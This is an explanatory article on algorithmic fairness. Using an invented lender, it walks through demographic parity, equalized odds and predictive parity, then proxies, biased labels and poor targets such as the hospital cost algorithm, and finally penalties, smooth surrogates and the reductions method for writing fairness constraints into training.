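# Using explanations to detect bias and encode fairness constraints in machine learning models

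## The basic ideas of prediction, group fairness and explanation

The field of algorithmic fairness studies how machine learning models come to disadvantage particular groups and how to prevent it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces the field to the recognition that models optimized for accuracy can systematically disadvantage marginalized groups. For example, a credit model can raise a lender's overall profit while refusing minority applicants who would have repaid. Explainable AI is a separate field that develops ways for people to understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Many researchers expect explanations to help with fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, gathered such claims from 175 scientific articles and found that they were often vague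 about which kind of explanation is supposed to help with which kind of fairness. The rest of this section uses an invented lender to define explanation and fairness.

### A lender that predicts repayment

The lender offers small personal loans and keeps a record of every loan it has made. Each record holds what the lender knew on the day of the application, such as income, existing debts, missed payments, years in the current job and postcode. These are the inputs, which many papers call features. The record also holds the outcome, called the label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The inputs and labels of all past loans make up the training data.

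A learning algorithm uses the training data to find a model, here a formula that turns an applicant's inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The lender reads the score as the probability that the applicant will repay. The algorithm compares candidate formulas using a loss function, where a lower value means a better fit. A simple choice is the squared error, (score − label)², averaged over all past loans. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the borrower repaid and 0.81 if the borrower defaulted. Training adjusts the formula until the average stops falling.

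To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. Suppose the lender earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,000 on a default. Lending to someone with repayment probability p then earns 500p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average. This is more than zero only when p is above two thirds, so the lender sets its threshold there. With a lower threshold, the lender would approve more people who repay and also more who default.

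*Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook on explaining machine learning models, points out that the loss function of a loan model much like this one covers only defaults. The lender wants few defaults but also has a duty not to discriminate, and (score − label)² has no term for who the borrower is.

### Protected attributes, proxies and discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts discrimination. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) lists gender, religion, age, sexual orientation and race among the usual ones. A proxy is an unprotected input that carries information about a protected attribute. The paper's examples are zip code for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender. The lender's records have no column for race, but they include the postcode, which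 could act as a proxy for it.

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation because of that origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule would put people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. The directive applies to goods and services available to the public, including the lender's loans. If the lender subtracted points for an applicant's ethnicity, that would be direct discrimination. If it required five years at the same address, and recent moves were much more common in one ethnic group, it would have to justify the requirement.

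American writers usually call this pair disparate treatment and disparate impact. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, observe that a model trained without protected attributes is less prone to disparate treatment but can still produce disparate impact, so it needs to be checked. Checking for disparate impact mostly involves counting.

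### Three group criteria on one table

Counting is difficult in practice because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the lender runs a trial. It scores 200 new applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and records the model's decision on each. It then lends to all of them and waits to see who repays. In the table, "approved" and "refused" refer to the model's decisions.

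| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 36 | 18 |
| Approved, defaulted | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, repaid | 24 | 22 |
| Refused, defaulted | 28 | 54 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs. Here it is the share who repaid, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Such differences are common in real data. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined records of criminal defendants in Broward County, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

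In the formulas below, P(approved | A) is the share of group A that the model approves. If another condition follows the bar, the share is calculated only among group members who meet it.

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Group A's rate is (36 + 12)/100 = 0.48 and group B's is (18 + 6)/100 = 0.24, so the model fails. Auditors often allow some difference between the rates, up to a fixed cutoff. Ferrara gives the example of the four-fifths rule, under which the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 50%, so the model fails this test too.

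**Equalized odds** comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires the approval rates to match among the people who repay, and to match again among the people who default:

P(approved | repaid, A) = P(approved | repaid, B)

P(approved | defaulted, A) = P(approved | defaulted, B)

The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the model approves, which is 36/60 = 0.60 in group A and 18/40 = 0.45 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves, which is 12/40 = 0.30 in group A and 6/60 = 0.10 in group B. Both rates differ between the groups, so the model violates equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The model violates this too, because applicants who would repay are more likely to be approved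 in group A than in group B.

**Predictive parity** starts from the decision and looks at what followed. A favorable prediction has to be correct equally often in every group:

P(repaid | approved, A) = P(repaid | approved, B)

In group A, 36 of the 48 approved applicants repaid, and in group B, 18 of 24 did. Both shares are 0.75, so the model satisfies predictive parity. A related condition, calibration, compares the groups at each value of the score instead of pooling everyone above the threshold. Chouldechova explains that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, because the scores may be distributed differently within each group.

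The same 200 decisions pass one criterion and fail two. Chouldechova proved that whenever base rates differ, an imperfect model with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The model's decision matched the outcome for 64 of the 100 applicants in group A and 72 of the 100 in group B, so group B looks better served on accuracy alone.

The meaning of "positive" varies between fields. For the lender, a positive is an approval, which the applicant wants. In the tools that Chouldechova studied, a positive is a high-risk rating, which can bring a defendant a stricter penalty. A false positive at the lender is a loan to someone who defaults, while a false positive in court is a high-risk rating for someone who would not have reoffended.

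All these criteria compare groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Two applicants' chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants on a measure of similarity made for the task. If that measure runs from 0 to 1, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 could have approval chances at most five percentage points apart. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organization might propose it.

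An auditor can use a group fairness criterion to measure a finished model. The criterion becomes a fairness constraint when the lender, while building the model, requires it to meet a condition on group outcomes as well as predict well. For example, the lender might look for the formula with the smallest average loss among those whose approval rates for the two groups differ by at most five percentage points.

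### Kinds of explanation

The group criteria use only three facts about each applicant: group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore the inputs and the form of the model. A lender that weights postcode heavily and a lender that never records it could produce the same table. To tell these lenders apart, an auditor needs to know how the inputs lead to the score.

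An auditor can read this directly from some models. A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An example is a rule that approves anyone who earns over $30,000 and has missed no payment in two years. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the textbook with the loan example, describes such models as interpretable by design. It calls only the simplest ones entirely interpretable, such as very short decision trees or linear formulas with very few terms. A regression with hundreds of inputs is not entirely interpretable, though a reader can still interpret each coefficient separately.

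A neural network is at the other extreme, since one prediction may take millions of multiplications. People use post-hoc explanations for such models, which a separate method computes after training. Many of these methods alter a sample of data and summarize how the model's predictions change, without using the model's internal workings. To find out how much the lender's model depends on income, for instance, an analyst can shuffle incomes among the applicants and measure how much the prediction error grows.

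We can learn about a model as a whole by shuffling a column, but we need an explanation of a single decision to see why one person was unsuccessful. Anderson and Visweswaran give both kinds of explanation for a model that estimates young children's risk of urinary tract infection. For one child, they list how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk relative to the model's average. For the whole model, they average the size of these shifts over all the children and rank the inputs by the result. A refused borrower would usually want an explanation of the single decision, while a regulator would usually want one of the whole model.

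Three types of explanation matter most for fairness. Suppose an applicant from group B scores 0.48, well under the threshold, at a lender whose average score is 0.55.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. The best-known version, the Shapley value, averages an input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. For this applicant it might assign +0.10 to income, −0.12 to a missed payment and −0.05 to the postcode, which add up to −0.07 because the applicant's score is 0.07 below the average.

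A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Fragkathoulas and colleagues write it as a search for the closest input x′ to the applicant's input x that gets a different decision: minimize distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). For example, the search might show that the lender would have approved the same person with $4,000 less debt. Because an applicant can pay down debt, this would also count as recourse, meaning the changes a refused person could make to obtain a favorable decision.

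A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A concept direction is a direction in these activations that tracks a concept such as gender, so the term applies only to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. If the lender used a language model to read application letters, a researcher could measure how far a letter's activations lie along the gender direction, or shift them along it and see whether the recommendation changes.

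### Learning about unfairness and changing it

People use explanations of all these types for two purposes, which Deck and colleagues call "epistemic" and "substantial". An epistemic use helps someone observe a fairness property of a model, such as whether it relies on a protected attribute, while a substantial use changes the property. Fragkathoulas and colleagues sort the research into three groups. Explanations in the first two help to measure unfairness and to understand its causes, without changing the model, and those in the third help to design remedies.

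Suppose the lender computes feature attributions for all 200 applicants in the trial and finds that the postcode lowers scores far more often in group B than in group A. The model would still refuse the 22 people in group B who went on to repay. To change that, the lender has to change the model, for example by retraining it without the postcode or adding a fairness constraint. It then has to fill in the table again from the new decisions, because an explanation of the old model is no evidence about the new model's approval rates.

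## Why a model trained for accuracy can discriminate

The lender's learning algorithm looks for the formula f with the lowest average loss over n past loans:

L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ holds the inputs of borrower i and yᵢ is that borrower's label. The formula has no separate term for the borrower's group, so even if the lender records ethnicity as an input, training treats it like any other input and uses it wherever it reduces the error.

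### The lender's second duty

A lending model's loss function accounts for defaults but not for the lender's duty not to discriminate. *Importance of Interpretability* treats that duty as an additional constraint and, following Doshi-Velez and Kim, attributes the need for explanations to incomplete problem statements like this one. The chapter recommends using explanations as a debugging tool to find bias in the trained model.

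Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the same mismatch in hiring. An employer wants an algorithm that improves productivity and is also ethical and legal, but usually cannot optimize directly for ethics or legality. Lipton adds that accuracy offers little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

Suppose the lender tests two models on 100 applicants from each group, and again lends to everyone to learn who repays. In each group, 60 people repay.

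| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, defaulted | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Refused, repaid | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Refused, defaulted | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models make 40 mistakes in 200 decisions. If we count an approval as a score of 1 and a refusal as 0, each mistake adds 1 to the squared error, so both models have an average loss of 0.2. They also earn the same profit of $30,000, because each approves 100 people who repay, gaining $500 per loan, and 20 who default, losing $1,000 per loan.

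The approval gap between groups A and B is 0 points for Model 1 and 40 points for Model 2, because Model 2 makes all its mistakes in group A in the applicant's favor and all its mistakes in group B against the applicant. The base rates are equal, so Chouldechova's conflict between fairness criteria does not arise, and Model 1 satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Model 1 is also as accurate as Model 2, so a lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer it.

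Exact ties like this are rare. In practice, features of the data often make the less fair model the one with the lower loss.

### Proxies

Training makes a model use any input that lowers the loss. If people in one postcode defaulted more often in the past, a model that gives applicants from that postcode lower scores will fit the records better, whoever lives there. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists surnames and occupations as other possible proxies for protected traits. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, adds that the length of an applicant's credit history could be valuable for predicting repayment but could also be a proxy for age, since young people have not had time to build a long history.

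Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the combined strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The score was 0.93 for gender in a set of income records, above 0.99 for gender in chest X-rays, and only 0.69 for ethnicity in records of criminal defendants.

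A proxy does most harm when the labels are already tilted against the group it reveals.

### Labels that record past unfair treatment

Suppose a lender trains its model on loan officers' past decisions, because it has no repayment data for the people they refused. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) models a case in which 10% of the people in a poor neighborhood who could repay are refused because of bias. The training data label these people as bad applicants. A model that minimizes error on such data learns to repeat the refusals, and a test against the same records would count those refusals as correct.

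Inputs can also be distorted. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which makes women who took maternity leave look less stable than they are. Even accurate repayment records do not fully remove the problem, because a default may be partly caused by someone else's discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that an employer's discrimination against a disabled person can make it harder for that person to repay a loan.

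To see how much biased labels matter, Ceccon and colleagues took seven datasets and changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones in the training data. They then trained ordinary models, without the protected attribute as an input, and tested them on unaltered records. In a separate experiment, they kept the original labels but removed the disadvantaged group's records from training. The table gives some of their results. Its last four columns show how far the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell below the other group's, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

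| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | No change | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | >0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

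Flipping a fifth of the labels more than doubled the gap in the income data and barely moved it in the employment data, largely because the income data has stronger proxies for group membership. A model can use strong proxies to learn that the unfavorable labels belong to one group, and then lower only that group's scores. If the proxies are too weak to separate the groups, the false labels lower everyone's scores. In the employment data, the true positive rate fell in both groups, which kept the gap small but made the model worse for everyone. The "unaltered" records may also contain older biases, which this design cannot measure.

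### A target that stands in badly for what matters

A label can be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from American hospitals, many of which use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health records. Their main sample covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

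The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. But the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only cost, the outcome the algorithm was predicting, would have found little wrong. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

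The two results can both be true because black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how sick black patients are.

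The researchers estimated the effect on admissions with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used health outcomes that a real algorithm would have to predict, so it does not show what a better algorithm would achieve.

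In one experiment, researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

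Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They left the rest of the training process unchanged and did not add race to the inputs.

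*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports similar problems in algorithms throughout the American healthcare system, based on work with dozens of organizations. It advises organizations to list all their algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones and set up structures to prevent new cases. According to Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, the researchers have since applied the same lessons in financial technology and criminal justice. Later researchers have looked for ways to find a bad target with less data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a method called AEquity picked out the less biased target from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

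A poor target also undermines the common advice to give a model as many inputs as possible. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines models that predict arrest because nobody can observe all crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on offending, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes there to be arrested as often. A model that includes neighborhood will still give this person the higher risk score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

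Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, for a model that is linear in an input, dropping that input helps if it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded target and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other inputs. Developers can rarely check the correlation with the true outcome. The researchers had real data on 25,918 felony arrest cases but had to simulate who later committed a crime.

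### Too little data on a group

Average loss also gives small groups little weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write it as a sum over groups. For two groups that make up shares α_A and α_B of the data, this is:

L(f) = α_A L_A(f) + α_B L_B(f)

If group B makes up 5% of the data, cutting its average loss from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the overall average loss by only 0.01. Cutting group A's average loss by just over 0.01 has the same effect. When lowering one group's loss would raise the other's, training usually favors the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which can be very accurate overall and still make many errors on minority accents.

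The imbalance can grow if dissatisfied people leave and the developer retrains on those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that had two groups of users of equal size and served both about equally well at first. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, and the retrained model then favored the larger group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

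Ceccon and colleagues found a much weaker effect in ordinary datasets. When they removed the disadvantaged group from training altogether (last column of their results above), the gap widened clearly for gender in the income data and the X-rays, but hardly changed in the other three rows. One likely explanation is that the same inputs predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn what it needs from the majority. A group's small share of the data matters more when the groups need different rules, as speakers with different accents do.

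Collecting more data on a group can backfire if its labels are biased. With a fifth of the favorable labels flipped, Ceccon and colleagues found a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons when they left the group out of training entirely. Most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs, so they are better taken as a reason to collect data carefully than as a reason to exclude any group.

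### Deleting the protected attribute

Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not necessarily stop a model from treating groups differently. The hospital algorithm did not use race as an input, and a simple calculation shows how such a model can still discriminate.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people, 60 of whom would repay a loan, but loan officers used to refuse a third of those in group B who would repay. The labels then mark 60 people in group A and 40 in group B as good. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. The north has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, while the south has 10 from group A and 90 from group B. Within each group, the share of good labels is the same in the north and the south.

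The score that minimizes squared error in each postcode is its share of good labels:

North: (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10)/100 = 0.58

South: (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90)/100 = 0.42

The average score is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.564 in group A and 0.436 in group B. With the group column, the averages would have been 0.60 and 0.40. Deleting that column reduces the gap from 20 points to about 13, and the remaining gap comes entirely from postcode, which would have had no weight if the group column had been included. A lender that approved everyone who scored above 0.5 would accept 90% of group A and 10% of group B, even though both groups are equally likely to repay.

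If both groups were spread evenly across the two postcodes, every score would be 0.50 and there would be no gap. Deletion can therefore work when proxies are weak. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), it outperformed explicit fairness measures on synthetic loan data. The researchers caution that real lending data may contain stronger proxies.

A lender could also delete the proxies. When Ceccon and colleagues removed, one by one, the inputs most closely correlated with the protected attribute, biased labels had less and less effect on the gap. But the lender may lose useful information about repayment with each input it deletes. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), American creditors can and do use proxies for race, presumably because these inputs are strongly correlated with repayment.

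Lenders therefore have to decide which proxies are acceptable, and Sharma reports that they often do so using both judgment and correlations. An overall correlation can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma instead looks for the range of values in which the group makes up the largest share of applicants, and flags the input if that share exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to depend on the group's size. A threshold of 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants is equivalent to about 37% for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma proposes adjusting the values of flagged inputs instead of deleting the column. For example, a lender might cap the recorded length of credit history so that it reveals less about age but still helps to predict repayment.

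## How a fairness criterion is written into training

To include fairness in training, the lender first has to turn its chosen criterion into a number. For demographic parity, this number, gap(f), can be the difference between the approval rates of groups A and B under formula f. For equalized odds, it could be the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates.

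In the constrained form of the problem, the lender sets a tolerance ε and looks for the most accurate formula within it:

minimize L(f) subject to gap(f) ≤ ε

In the penalized form, the lender sets no limit. It adds the gap to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda):

minimize L(f) + λ · gap(f)

Setting ε to 0.05 gives the five-point limit from the earlier example. A λ of 0.05 doesn't translate directly into a limit, because λ only controls how heavily training penalizes the gap.

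### What lambda decides

Suppose the lender measures loss as the share of wrong decisions and has a choice of three models.

| | Error | Gap | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.185 | 0.230 |
| Model Q | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.220 |
| Model R | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Model P beats Model R only when 0.17 + 0.30λ is less than 0.20, so λ must be below 0.1. A lender that sets λ to 0.1 treats a ten-point approval gap as equivalent to one extra mistake per 100 decisions. The lender can't tell from the loan records whether that trade-off is right, so choosing λ is a value judgment.

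Model Q never has the lowest total. P has the lowest when λ is below 0.1, and R has the lowest when λ is above 0.1. But a lender with a tolerance of 0.20 would choose Q, because it is the most accurate model within the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove with a small example that a fixed penalty can miss the solution to the constrained problem whatever its weight. They argue that this is a real risk for neural networks. In simpler, convex problems, each tolerance has a value of λ that gives the same answer, but the lender still has to find it. When Ramirez and colleagues repeated an experiment in which at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty.

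They also object that penalties make a requirement easy to weaken. A developer who lowers the penalty's weight, λ, allows a larger gap, but the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a constraint's tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 visibly changes a stated requirement, and an auditor can check whether the model meets it.

One way to solve the constrained problem is to let λ change during training. After each step, the algorithm updates it with a step size η:

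λ ← max(0, λ + η(gap − ε))

With η = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.30, λ rises from 0 to 0.125. If the gap then falls to 0.04, λ drops to 0.12, and accuracy gets slightly more relative weight in training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet the limit on its training data and still exceed it on new data. They also accept penalties when fairness is one preference among several rather than a fixed requirement.

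### Smooth stand-ins for the gap

Many learning algorithms adjust the formula a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the total fastest. They find this direction from the gradient, which measures how the total responds to tiny changes in the formula. An approval rate usually doesn't respond to such changes. If a small change raises an applicant's score from 0.60 to 0.61, the lender still refuses the loan, because the threshold is two thirds. When the score crosses the threshold, the approval rate of a group of 100 people jumps by one percentage point. The gap in approval rates is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps.

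Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the gap with a quantity that changes smoothly:

covariance = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to one group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of z. The term d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the boundary between approval and refusal, and is negative on the refusal side. The covariance is zero when both groups have the same average distance. Zafar and colleagues required the covariance to stay between −c and c. This keeps the training problem convex for the linear models they used, so a standard algorithm can solve it.

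In their experiments, a smaller covariance went with more equal rates of favorable predictions, but they describe the relation as "only empirically observed". The covariance can be zero even when the rates are far apart. Suppose four applicants in group A have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3 from the boundary, and four in group B have distances of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the lender approves three people in group A and one in group B. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness (2023)* lists several published counterexamples, some of which also depend on people far from the boundary.

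Another stand-in is the difference between the groups' average losses. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) limited this difference while training small neural networks to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. They used 17,917 census records and compared white people with everyone else. Ordinary training gave a test error of 20.9% and a score of 0.155 on a measure of equalized-odds violation, where lower is fairer. The constrained algorithm with the best compromise between error and fairness had an error of 22.3% and a score of 0.108. Using a penalty instead changed both figures less, giving an error of 21.1% and a score of 0.141.

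The algorithm that best satisfied the limit on losses, a stand-in for fairness, scored 0.168, and its decisions were no fairer than those from ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues add that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for constrained problems as general as theirs.

### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to work with the gap in actual decisions. They reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs, so the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each record. For demographic parity, it goes through these steps:

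1. Train a model on the original records.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise the penalties on the constraints that the model violates. Approvals become more expensive in a group with too many of them and cheaper in a group with too few.
4. Convert the new costs into weights and train another model.
5. Repeat until neither a different model nor different penalties could improve the result by more than a small preset amount.

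Suppose the groups are of equal size and the model approves group A too often. Normally a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. If the penalties now add 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in group A and take 0.2 off in group B, the next training run uses these weights:

| | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
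| Group B, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each record's weight is the difference between the penalties for approving and refusing the borrower. Training the new model will put more emphasis on approving people in group B who repay and refusing people in group A who default. If the adjustment grew beyond 1, approving a defaulter in group B would carry a smaller penalty than refusing one, and the algorithm would train on that record as if the borrower had repaid.

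The method keeps all the models it trains. For each applicant, the lender draws one of them at random and follows its decision, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps a single model. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

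The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when it makes decisions. The method cannot enforce predictive parity, because that criterion covers only the people the model approves, and this set changes with every new model. Its fairness guarantee on new data is also weaker for small groups. For most types of model, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of group size, so it is roughly ten times as wide for 100 records as for 10,000.

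Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, reoffending, law students and Dutch occupations. It generally matched or beat the older methods they tried. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose more in the Dutch data.

### A test on medical and criminal records

A more recent test shows how much the loss of accuracy can vary. Anderson and Visweswaran applied the reductions method, with equalized odds as the constraint, to three datasets. These cover urinary tract infections in feverish children aged two or younger, reoffending, and major bleeding in patients who take blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat. In each dataset they compared Black people with everyone else, using four types of model. The table shows accuracy before and after the constraint was applied, and the range of equalized-odds gaps across the four models.

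| | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7 | 9 | 210 |
| Test records | 387 | 2,037 | 15,959 |
| Gap before | 0.294–0.536 | 0.309–0.401 | 0.002–0.077 |
| Gap after | 0.033–0.159 | 0.029–0.065 | 0.002–0.044 |
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Accuracy, random forest | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Accuracy, boosted trees | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
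| Accuracy, neural network | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The constraint greatly reduced the gaps in the infection and reoffending data, but the neural network for infections became useless. Its recall (true positive rate) fell from 0.53 to 0.01, corresponding to finding 73 of 138 infected children before the constraint and 2 afterwards. Equalized odds only requires the rates to match between groups, and they match almost perfectly when a model misses nearly every infection in both groups.

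Accuracy doesn't show this failure, because the constrained network was right about 64% of the children, the same share as if every child were labeled free of infection. The other models did better. Logistic regression found slightly more of the infections (recall rose from 0.49 to 0.52), but only half of its positive predictions were correct, down from 66%.

Accuracy barely changed in the bleeding data, where the gaps were already small. These results may also not apply well to real patients. Only 2.3% of the patients had a major bleed, but the figures for logistic regression are consistent with each other only if about half of the test records were positive. The researchers probably duplicated or generated bleeding cases to balance the data. If copies of the same patients ended up in both the training and test sets, that would help explain accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99.

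Anderson and Visweswaran then looked at how the constraint changed the models' explanations. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their Shapley values before and after adding the constraint, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
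| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The ranking changed little for logistic regression and most for the neural networks. The change could also differ by race. For the random forest that predicted reoffending, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among the others. A doctor who had learned which inputs mattered in the old model could therefore be wrong about the new one.

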